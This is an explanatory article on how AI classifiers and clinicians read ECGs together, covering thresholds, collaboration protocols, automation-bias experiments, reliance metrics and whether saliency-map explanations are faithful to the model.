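# Explanations and deferral in ECG classification: how clinicians work with AI readings

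## How do a classifier and a clinician read an ECG together?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the skin. Doctors order one for chest pain, palpitations, fainting or breathlessness, and most ECG machines have software that prints a suggested diagnosis next to the trace. A clinician then checks and corrects the suggestion, a step known as the over-read, and the clinician's diagnosis is final. Hospitals can choose who looks at the trace first, whether the software shows a reason for its diagnosis, and whether it offers a diagnosis at all when the trace is hard to read.

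### What the trace shows

A standard clinical ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest, to record the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads, usually for about ten seconds. A normal heartbeat produces a regular sequence of waves and segments. The P wave, a small bump, appears as activation spreads through the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as activation spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The ST segment, a roughly flat stretch, comes next, followed by the T wave as the ventricles recover electrically.

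Readers judge the shapes of these marks and measure the distances between them. A raised ST segment can be a sign of a heart attack. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds, and a longer one means the signal passes slowly from the atria to the ventricles. Certain drugs can lengthen the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and this can cause dangerous rhythms.

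Our running example is atrial fibrillation (AF), in which the atria quiver instead of contracting in step, raising the risk of stroke. During AF, the ECG trace has no P waves, and the gaps between QRS complexes vary without pattern. *Short Single-Lead ECG Signal Delineation-Based Deep Learning* describes an AF detector in which a neural network marks out the waves and a rule then checks for these two signs. Both signs can mislead, because extra beats that start early in the atria also make the rhythm irregular, and noise from a patient's trembling can hide P waves.

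### From trace to reading

Older ECG software follows rules that people wrote. It finds the waves, measures them and compares the measurements with fixed cut-offs. *Artificial intelligence for electrocardiographic diagnosis of perioperative myocardial ischaemia*, a review of 177 studies, describes transparency as the main advantage of this design, since anyone can audit the logic. However, the software can use only the features and rules that somebody thought to include.

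A neural network takes in the raw signal and learns its own features from labelled examples. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) trained one on more than 2.3 million ECGs from a telehealth service in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, as described in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*. In this type of network, short filters slide along the trace and respond to local shapes, later layers combine those responses over longer stretches, and training adjusts the filters until the outputs match the labels. The trained network contains no explicit rule such as "no P waves", so anyone who wants to know why it called a trace AF has to work that out from the outside, using explanation methods.

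The network's mistakes also differed from those of a rule-based program. Most involved interval measurements in borderline cases. For example, it would label a heart rate slightly above 50 beats per minute as sinus bradycardia (an abnormally slow but otherwise normal rhythm), although the researchers' definition set the limit at 50. The network had learned only roughly where this limit lies, whereas a rule-based program applies it exactly, provided it has measured the rate correctly.

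Ribeiro and colleagues' model is a multi-label classifier. For each ECG, it scores six abnormalities separately from 0 to 1. The scores need not add up to 1, because a patient can have AF and a conduction block at the same time. The developers set a threshold for each diagnosis, and the software reports an abnormality only when its score is at or above that threshold.

Two numbers describe how well a threshold works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags; specificity is the share of people without it whom the software leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and costs specificity. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score, which is

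F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity),

where precision is the share of flagged people who do have the condition. For AF this produced a sensitivity of 0.769 and a specificity of 1.000 on 827 test ECGs. The figures look exact, but only 13 of those ECGs showed AF. The network found ten and missed three, and one more hit would have lifted its sensitivity to 0.846.

*Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* compared a neural network with conventional software at telling normal from abnormal traces, and much of the apparent difference between them came from their thresholds. At the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, the network had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.84, and it classified 83% of the ECGs correctly. The conventional software had a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.43 and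 an accuracy of 57%. When the researchers lowered the network's threshold to 0.022, so that it also caught 95% of the abnormal traces, its accuracy dropped to 52%.

A score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of disease. The proportion of patients with that score who have the disease may be much higher or lower, and it can differ between hospitals. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested a model on another institution's data and recalibrated it there. A clinician cannot tell from the score alone whether anyone has done this at their own hospital.

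### Diagnoses that a cardiologist can check, and others

When software reports AF, a cardiologist can check the same ECG for P waves and point to any mistake the software made. Expert readings are the reference standard for most diagnoses of this kind. In 171 of the 177 studies in the ischaemia review, the reference was a cardiologist's annotation, so an "error" by the model meant a disagreement with that annotation. Experts do not always agree. The two cardiologists who labelled Ribeiro and colleagues' test set had an agreement of 0.831 on AF and 0.741 on first-degree AV block (a long PR interval), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. A third specialist settled the disputes.

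Since about 2019, researchers have also trained networks to predict things that no reader can see on the trace. The best-established target is a low ejection fraction, a sign that the heart is pumping weakly. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it with each beat, and measuring it normally takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes the network that started this line of work, which Attia and colleagues trained on ECGs paired with echocardiograms. It detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

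Those are good figures for such a cheap test, but most of its alarms may still be false. If 30 out of 1,000 patients have an ejection fraction that low, the network would flag about 26 of them, along with about 139 patients whose ejection fraction is higher. Roughly one alarm in six would be right, and the clinician could not tell from the trace which ones were.

Such tools have reached ordinary practice. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared EchoNext, which NewYork-Presbyterian (2026) describes as the first cleared tool for detecting hidden structural heart disease from ECGs. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a patient counts as positive if they have any of several findings, including an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a thickened ventricular wall, high pressure in the lung arteries, or moderate to severe valve disease. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist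 who led the work, says in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025) that "it detects diseases cardiologists can't from an ECG."

A network can recognise AF on a trace that shows it, and it can also estimate from a regular trace with P waves whether the patient has AF that comes and goes. *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics*, a review, summarises work by Gruwez and colleagues, who trained a network for this second task on 494,042 ECGs. Its sensitivity and specificity were each about 80%. A cardiologist who over-reads such a regular trace will correctly find a normal rhythm, which does not contradict a prediction of intermittent AF.

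So the clinician's job in reviewing an AI reading depends on whether the diagnosis is visible on the ECG. If it is, the clinician can correct the reading. If not, the clinician can check that the recording is clean, weigh the alarm against the patient's history, and decide whether to order a test that would confirm or rule out the diagnosis. EchoNext's developers ran the model on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without showing doctors the results, and it marked about 9% as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of those high-risk patients had their first echocardiogram, ordered for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of the scans found structural heart disease. The rest were false alarms, which doctors could identify only with a scan.

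Newer systems show answers that a reader can check from the ECG on the same screen as answers that a reader can't. In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer free-form questions about an ECG. It can report the heart rate, which a reader can check with a ruler, and estimate the volume of the ventricles, which otherwise requires a magnetic resonance scan. Readers have to know which answers they can check, because both kinds may well be worded equally fluently.

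### Protocols

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, named this division of labour the human-AI collaboration protocol. A protocol specifies how competent practitioners use AI tools to do a particular job. They describe a protocol along five dimensions, illustrated here with AF.

| Dimension | What it settles | For an AF classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | What the AI can do | Classify the trace, or retrieve similar past ECGs |
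| Fit | Where it enters the work | Before or after the clinician's own diagnosis |
| Optimization | What its developers tuned it for | Few missed cases, or scores that match real frequencies |
| Output | What appears on the screen | A bare label, a score, a label with a reason |
| Target | Who uses it | A heart-rhythm specialist, or an emergency doctor at night |

Whether AI helps people read ECGs depends on who the readers are, what the model shows them and when they see it, all of which can change while the model stays the same. A result for trainees who see only a label before they decide may therefore not apply to cardiologists who see a score after they decide.

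An invented case illustrates the main ways a classifier and a clinician can work together. A woman of 70 has palpitations. Her ECG shows a normal rhythm with extra atrial beats, but the P waves are small and noise hides some of them. The classifier gives atrial fibrillation (AF) a score of 0.62, which is above its threshold of 0.5, so it wrongly labels the ECG as AF.

In an AI-first protocol, the clinician sees the AI's reading together with the trace and then records a diagnosis. The AI's label may prompt the clinician to search carefully for P waves, or it may make them less inclined to search. In a human-first protocol, the clinician records a diagnosis, such as "normal rhythm with extra beats", before seeing the AI's reading, and can then keep or change it. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) used this order for diseases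 of the heart muscle. Six cardiologists first read the ECGs alone, with a mean accuracy of 0.646, and then saw the score and diagnosis of a model whose accuracy was 0.829.

Under deferral, the model leaves uncertain cases to a clinician. The share of cases on which it does give a reading is its coverage. If the hospital had set the software to defer whenever the score was between 0.3 and 0.7, the woman's ECG would have arrived without a label. Ribeiro and colleagues envisioned a similar arrangement for regions short of specialists, in which software would handle most ECGs and cardiologists would read only the complex ones. A simple band like this would not have caught the mistake if the score had been 0.97, a problem that better deferral rules try to address.

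In the last arrangement, the familiar AI reading with a later over-read, the software's reading goes into the record at once and a physician confirms or edits it afterwards. The woman's doctor may see "atrial fibrillation" and start treatment before anyone has checked her ECG for P waves. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, describe rule-based reading with over-read as efficient but inconsistently accurate, and cite one study that found errors in 39% of automated readings.

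Physicians who over-read ECGs at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, changed 31.3% of the software's draft reports. This figure comes from *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025), which compared the draft with the final report for 159,630 ECGs from 2011 to 2023. When the draft mentioned an anterior infarct (damage to the front wall of the heart), physicians deleted the term 44.6% of the time. Any difference in wording counted as a change, and an unchanged report could still be wrong, so these figures are not error rates.

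### Following and overruling

Automation bias means following a computer's wrong advice when one would otherwise have been right. For example, a clinician who would have read an ECG correctly alone might write "atrial fibrillation" because the software did. This is easy to observe in a human-first protocol, where the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. An AI-first protocol has no such record, so researchers have to compare groups of readers with and without the AI.

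Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Avoiding automation bias is not enough, because a clinician could do that by ignoring the software altogether. Here the clinician should keep the reading of "normal rhythm", but on the next trace should accept the software's reading if it has found AF that the clinician missed.

Complementarity is a stricter test, which requires clinician and AI together to be more accurate than either alone. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that in the EchoNext study, 13 cardiologists had an accuracy of 64% when they read the ECGs unaided and 69% once they saw the model's risk score. The model alone reached 77%. The AI therefore helped the cardiologists, but by overruling it they ended up eight points less accurate than the model alone. EchoNext's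 developers, quoted in AJMC (2025), wrote that this result "warrants further exploration". One plausible reason is that the cardiologists could not see the disease on the ECG. A reader who cannot see what the model responds to has little basis for telling its mistakes from its correct readings, and will overrule both.

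## How far does a computer's reading sway the clinician who checks it?

The cardiologists in the EchoNext study lost accuracy by overruling a model on diseases they could not see on the trace. Experiments going back to 2003 suggest that a wrong computer reading also does some harm when the diagnosis is visible and the clinician can check the reading against the waves. The early experiments used conventional software that predated neural networks for this task, so their accuracy figures apply only to that period, but the task of checking a printed diagnosis is the same today.

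### Experiments with printed diagnoses

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 residents (doctors training in a specialty) read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) write in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* that incorrect diagnoses influenced the residents significantly. They went on to run a much larger experiment at a university hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic.

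The study's readers were 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties such as oncology and gastroenterology, on average in their third year after medical school. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart, which produced 9,000 readings. In one round, the ECGs came without a diagnosis. In another, each came with a single suggested diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately made half of these wrong. In the last round, each ECG came with four suggestions, one of them right. Half of the fellows started with the round without suggestions and half with the single-suggestion round, so that practice would not favour either round. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses.

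Cardiology fellows agreed with the single suggestion 89.6% of the time when it was right and 30.7% of the time when it was wrong. The other fellows agreed with it 87.5% and 42.3% of the time, though the difference between the two groups on wrong suggestions could be due to chance. Cardiology fellows generally read ECGs better than the others, but the two groups did equally well when given a correct suggestion.

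The fellows would have made some of the same mistakes without the suggestion, so the 42% agreement rate overstates how often it misled them. To estimate the suggestion's effect, Novotny and colleagues compared the odds of a correct reading (correct readings divided by incorrect ones), adjusting for the readers' experience, specialty and confidence. Compared with a wrong suggestion, no suggestion made the odds 1.40 times as high, and a correct one made them 10.87 times as high. By this measure, a correct suggestion raised the odds nearly eightfold compared with no suggestion, while a wrong one cut them by a bit less than a third.

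Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 readings that appear to come from the same experiment, so their results are not independent support. They report that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among other fellows. It is unclear whether these are percentage points, and whether the drop is from unaided accuracy or from accuracy with a correct suggestion. Drops from unaided accuracy would be hard to reconcile with an odds ratio of only 1.40. If they are percentage-point drops from accuracy with a correct suggestion, cardiology fellows read about 46% of ECGs correctly when the suggestion was wrong and other fellows about 29%, compared with nearly 90% for both groups when it was right.

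The fellows also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, but these ratings were a poor guide to who had misread the ECG. Without suggestions, the correlation between confidence and the quality of the reading was 0.21 in both groups, where 1 would be a perfect match. With wrong suggestions, it fell to 0.12 for cardiology fellows and 0.15 for the others. Bond and colleagues also tried to use confidence, age, experience and specialty to predict whether a reading was correct. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital therefore could not find the misled readings by rechecking the ones doctors felt unsure about.

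Overall, the fellows did better with four suggestions than with one. Novotny and colleagues think a list stops readers from fixing on a single answer, and they recommend that manufacturers consider offering one. However, the list always included the right answer, which real software cannot guarantee, and every fellow saw the lists last, after reading the same traces twice. We can't determine from this experiment how much either factor contributed to the gain. The single suggestions were artificial too, since half were wrong and the fellows knew nothing about the patients.

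A wrong computer reading can also change what a doctor does without changing how the doctor interprets the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, randomly assigned just over a hundred residents to see one ECG with or without an incorrect computer reading. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those who saw the wrong reading recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), the shares were 54% and 25%. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may differ in other cases. Most other experiments on this subject score only the diagnosis, so they could miss this kind of harm.

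### Do better models help?

Doctors miss some of conventional software's mistakes in practice as well as in experiments. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 89 Swedish primary care patients whose ECGs were misread by software as AF or the related rhythm atrial flutter. Their physicians did not correct 36 of these readings.

A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might be more likely to accept each one. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (2025), a cardiology editorial, argues that more accurate tools may increase automation bias because doctors come to rely on them. Suppose old software is wrong on 20% of ECGs and doctors accept 30% of its mistakes, while a new model is wrong on 5% and doctors accept 80% of its mistakes. The share of ECGs with an accepted mistake would still fall from 6% to 4%, even though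 automation bias would be much worse.

The most striking figures on misplaced trust come from mammography rather than ECG reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, which established its credibility. The next 40 mammograms included 12 with wrong suggestions. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

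On ECGs, the effect of experience may be less consistent. At Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the software's drafts, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures reflect physicians' willingness to edit but don't measure the quality of their judgment.

Few experiments have tested how clinicians respond to mistakes by current ECG models. Cabitza and colleagues ran an ECG experiment in Siena with a simulated AI, and Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) showed 23 physicians in Würzburg ECGs with or without markings on the relevant segments. Two registered studies would test the question more directly. *Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs* is a trial planned for 710 participants, in which specialists read ECGs with or without a neural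 network's suggestion that the trace is normal. *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, scheduled for October to December 2025, has physicians distinguish heart attacks from normal traces. Neither study appears to have published results yet.

The heart attack experiment will measure accuracy and "alignment", the distance between the physician's and the AI's estimates of the probability of a heart attack. Alignment shows how far the AI sways a physician if there is an unaided estimate for comparison. But a physician who moves towards a wrong estimate also becomes more aligned, so researchers can't tell useful influence from harmful influence without sorting the cases by who was right.

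### Eight patterns of reliance

In a human-first protocol, researchers can record whether the clinician's first reading, the AI's reading, and the clinician's final reading were each right. Cabitza and colleagues named each of the eight possible combinations.

An invented example illustrates them. A clinician reads 100 ECGs with an AI that is right on 70. The clinician's first reading is right on 35 of those 70, and on 12 of the 30 that the AI gets wrong. After seeing the AI's readings, the clinician adopts them on 21 of the 35 ECGs that only the AI got right, and keeps the first reading on 8 of the 12 that only the clinician got right. On the other ECGs, no reading changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

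| First reading | AI's reading | Final reading | Cabitza and colleagues' name | ECGs in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
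| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 35 |

"Over-reliance" here means following the AI against one's own first judgement, even when the AI is right and the change is beneficial. In the earlier example, a woman of 70 had extra atrial beats and the software mislabelled her ECG as AF. A clinician who first writes "normal rhythm" and then changes it to AF shows detrimental over-reliance, which is automation bias. One who keeps "normal rhythm" shows beneficial self-reliance.

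Many researchers use a simpler method that ignores the clinician's first reading. They count every wrong final reading as over-reliance if the AI was wrong, and as under-reliance if the AI was right. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that this mixes the AI's influence with mistakes people would have made anyway. In the example, this method counts 22 cases of over-reliance out of the AI's 30 errors, but the clinician had already misread 18 of those 22 ECGs before seeing the AI's reading. The clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only four cases.

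### Two rates

Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, proposed two rates that use only the cases in which exactly one of the two, clinician or AI, started out right. If both start out right, or both wrong, the outcome reveals little about whether the clinician can tell good advice from bad. The rates are:

correction rate = wrong first readings corrected when the AI was right / all wrong first readings when the AI was right

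retention rate = right first readings kept when the AI was wrong / all right first readings when the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call the correction rate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the retention rate relative self-reliance (RSR). In the example, the correction rate is 60% (21/35) and the retention rate is 67% (8/12). Appropriate reliance would bring both close to 100%. Someone who always follows the AI has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of zero, and someone who ignores it has the reverse.

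In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza and colleagues use four rates of their own but match the wrong ones to Schemmer and colleagues' pair. The text equates RSR with "relative beneficial trust", whose formula covers only cases where the clinician and the AI both started out right. The formulas show that the correction rate is their relative beneficial over-trust (RBOT) and the retention rate is their relative beneficial distrust (RBD). Casolin and colleagues' side-by-side table of the patterns supports this correspondence.

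Casolin and colleagues also describe a measure of automation bias from Cabitza's group. It divides the odds that the clinician switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one by the odds that the clinician keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong, with both odds calculated over all cases. A value above 1 means the clinician switches more often than they resist. In the example, the value is (4/96) / (8/92), or about 0.48. That seems healthy, but the calculation leaves out the 14 useful corrections the clinician refused, which need a separate measure.

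### What would make the pair better than the AI?

In the example, the AI's help raises the clinician's correct readings from 47 to 64 (35 + 21 + 8). But the AI alone gets 70 right, so there is no complementarity.

The clinician working with the AI reads 64 ECGs correctly, compared with 70 for the AI alone. The clinician keeps a right answer on 8 ECGs that the AI gets wrong, but sticks with a wrong answer on 14 that the AI gets right (70 + 8 − 14 = 64). The pair beats the AI only when the right answers kept outnumber the useful corrections refused.

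More scepticism would not be enough, because even a clinician who kept all 12 right answers, a retention rate of 100%, would total only 68. Accepting more of the useful corrections would be enough. If the clinician accepted 28 instead of 21 and still kept 8 right answers, the total would be 71. The correction rate therefore has to rise from 60% to 80% if the retention rate stays the same.

That last condition is hard to meet, because clinicians who become readier to accept corrections will probably accept more wrong ones too. If the clinician kept only 5 of the 12 right answers, they would need 31 useful corrections to reach 71. A clinician who accepted the AI's reading in every disagreement would score exactly 70, the same as the AI. The pair could score at most 82, by using the right answer whenever either of them had it.

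*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these two problems. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones as a different matter. The invented clinician followed the AI on 25 of the 47 ECGs where exactly one of them was right. Following it on 25 of those 47 chosen at random would give about 59 right readings in total, on average. The clinician got 64, so judgement about when to follow the AI added about five. The clinician had some ability to spot the AI's mistakes, but overruled it too often to match the 70 right readings that always following it would have given.

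The framework scores decisions by their expected payoff, which matters in medicine because some mistakes do more harm than others. Missing a heart attack is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, but the example counts each as one error. The total of 64 could therefore understate the good done by a clinician who overrules the AI mainly to avoid dangerous misses.

### The rates in a real experiment

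Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates among 46 physicians, though in dermatology, not on ECGs. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language model that looks up and cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The correction rate was 64.3% and the retention rate 64.6%, both close to the invented clinician's.

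Chanda and colleagues place this in the "appropriate reliance" part of their chart, but note that the physicians' reliance was not well calibrated. According to the published counts, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), about five points more accurate than the physicians were with its advice. The physicians kept 31 right answers when CORA's advice was wrong, but rejected 61 useful corrections. The counts imply that they also changed six right answers to wrong ones when CORA was right, which the two rates do not show.

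The retention rate is harder to measure than the correction rate. It rested on only 48 decisions, compared with 171 for the correction rate, because CORA was seldom wrong when a physician was right. Its 95% confidence interval therefore ran from 51.0% to 78.4%. The problem gets worse as models improve, since an ECG model that is right on 95 of 100 traces leaves at most five on which a reader can resist bad advice. Researchers can add wrong readings on purpose, as Novotny and colleagues did, but readers who notice that half the advice is wrong may start to distrust all of it.

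Both rates also require the clinician to read the ECG before seeing the computer's reading. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them people decided once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Committing to an answer first may change how people treat advice that contradicts it. Rates measured this way may therefore not predict well how the same clinician behaves when the diagnosis is already printed on the page, as it usually is with ECGs.

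Another limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, which about half of the papers acknowledged. Many of the experiments also asked participants how much they trusted the AI, but Raees and Papangelis warn that such ratings don't show whether people rely on it appropriately. For example, a cardiologist may distrust ECG software in general but still accept its wrong reading of a particular trace.

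## What can an ECG classifier show as an explanation, and is it true to the model?

Clinicians who check a computer's ECG reading accept some of its mistakes and reject some of its useful corrections. Showing a reason next to the reading might help them tell the two apart. For example, a cardiologist who could see that the software had mistaken noise for a P wave would know to ignore the reading. But the reason shown has to be the one that produced the reading. With a neural network, researchers have to either reconstruct that reason afterwards or build the network differently from the start.

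An invented ECG will help to compare the methods. A man of 74 has atrial fibrillation (AF). His ten-second trace has 13 QRS complexes, with gaps of 0.5 to 1.1 seconds between them, and a faintly trembling line in place of the P waves. A network gives AF a score of 0.93. A cardiologist would agree, because the P waves are missing and the rhythm is irregular. The network may have used both signs, only one, or something no cardiologist would consider.

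### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines this more strictly for explanation maps of an image, which should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a cardiologist would expect, and useful if it leads to a better decision.

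An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the network learned to recognise AF by an electrical hum, because the ward that treated most of the AF patients in its training data had a faulty ECG machine. A map that marked the hum on the man's ECG would be faithful but implausible. It would also be very useful, because the cardiologist would stop relying on the network. A map that marked the missing P waves would be plausible but unfaithful, because the network relied on the hum instead.

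Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Local Inspection* that researchers commonly judge explanations by looking at a few examples, which mainly tests plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, and testing usefulness requires experiments with clinicians.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the ECG by how much each part affected the model's output. A ten-second, 12-lead ECG at 500 samples per second consists of 60,000 voltages, and the method gives each one a score. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes the main ways to do this: taking gradients, masking parts of the input, using Shapley values from game theory, and following a path from a baseline to the input.

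The simplest method is the plain gradient. If F is the AF score and xᵢ is the voltage at one moment in one lead, the gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score would change if that voltage rose slightly. The cardiologist sees colour wherever a small change in voltage would change the score. The gradient can miss the effect of larger changes. If the score rises with the height of a wave up to 1 millivolt and then levels off, a 2-millivolt wave has a gradient of zero, even though the wave is the reason the score is high. Gradients also tend to vary sharply from one sample to the next, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the ECG, each with a little random noise added.

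Integrated gradients, a path method, deals with the levelling-off problem. It starts from a baseline b, often a flat line, grows it gradually into the real trace x, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real trace). If the score in the example rises by 1 per millivolt before it levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 millivolts gives the wave the full credit of 1. The values for all the points add up to F(x) − F(b), the real trace's score minus the baseline's. However, the map depends on the baseline, and a flat line does not resemble any ECG from a beating heart.

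Shapley values average a point's contribution over all combinations of other points, which takes so much computation that software must approximate them. Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia Detection from Electrocardiograms*, compared four approximations. Two produced cluttered maps. The other two were smoother and often marked the expected waves, but the maps varied between ECGs with the same diagnosis. They matched human reasoning inconsistently for atrial premature beats, which readers recognise partly by their early timing. The network's input covered only 0.6 seconds around each beat, so it contained little information about timing.

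Grad-CAM, which researchers developed for photographs, uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the raw input. On an ECG, this layer contains a set of channels Aₖ(t), each of which is high at times when some pattern is present. Grad-CAM weights each channel by wₖ, the average over time of ∂F/∂Aₖ(t), and adds them up:

M(t) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(t))

Software then stretches M to the length of the ECG and shows it as a coloured strip along the time axis. The strip is usually coarse. If a network halves the length of the signal eight times, 5,000 samples become about 20 steps, each lasting half a second, which is much longer than a P wave or a normal QRS complex. If the network also merges the leads in its first layer, the strip is the same for every lead.

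Researchers have used Grad-CAM to look for new ECG features as well as to check for known ones. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* applied its own version, ECGradCAM, to a network that told men's ECGs from women's with over 90% accuracy. The maps highlighted the downward slope of the R wave, the tall spike in the QRS complex. Cardiologists have no established criterion to compare this with, so the finding depends heavily on the maps being faithful to the network.

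Grad-CAM can also expose mistakes. In *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis*, Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues (2026) used it on a network that distinguishes AF from four other fast rhythms. In some cases where the network wrongly detected atrial flutter, the maps suggested that it had mistaken noise for extra P waves. Pantelidis and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM shows where a network focuses but not why.

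### Shape, timing and missing waves

Suppose the map of the man's ECG marks all 13 QRS complexes and little else. A network that measures the gaps between complexes, as a cardiologist does, could produce this map. Its score depends on where the complexes are, and changing the voltage on the steep side of a complex shifts its apparent position a little, so the gradient is large there. The gradient is small in the flat stretches between complexes because they contain nothing to measure from. A network that ignored timing and relied on some peculiarity in the shape of the complexes would also have large gradients on them. The two maps could look alike, but a cardiologist would have reason to trust only the first network.

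All such maps have this limit because they give each point a single number and, as Gumpfer and colleagues note, cannot represent relationships between points. *Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for the T wave, where a highlight could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval.

To tell the two networks apart, a researcher can cut out the man's 13 beats, paste them back at equal intervals and run the network again. The AF score should fall sharply if it depended on timing and barely change if it depended on shape. Without such a test, statistics about where the colour falls are weak evidence about rhythm diagnoses. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* found that 61.4% of the importance in its network fell on the QRS complex and describes this as in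 line with clinical expectations. That figure is consistent with a network that uses timing, a network that uses shape, or a map that simply favours tall waves.

The missing P waves are even harder to show. With a flat baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is almost zero where a P wave would be, so integrated gradients gives that stretch almost no credit, however much the network depends on it. Masking has the same problem, because replacing a nearly flat stretch with a flat line barely changes the input. The plain gradient can highlight the stretch, because raising the voltage there might lower the AF score, but it measures the effect of one sample at a time, and a P wave is a bump about 50 samples long. Even if the stretch is coloured, the cardiologist has to guess whether the colour refers to the absence of a P wave or to the faint trembling that replaced it.

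Gumpfer and colleagues measured how poorly maps highlight the low-amplitude parts of the trace. They trained one network for each of four conditions and compared the maps from 13 gradient-based methods with the regions that readers should inspect under clinical guidelines. For atrioventricular block, this region is the PR interval, which includes the place where the man's P waves are missing. Integrated gradients put 28.1% of its colour there, compared with 34.0% for random colouring. For ischaemia, the region is the ST segment. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs, put only 4.6% of its colour there, compared with 38.1% for random colouring. Both methods did very well on bundle branch blocks, which change the tall QRS complex.

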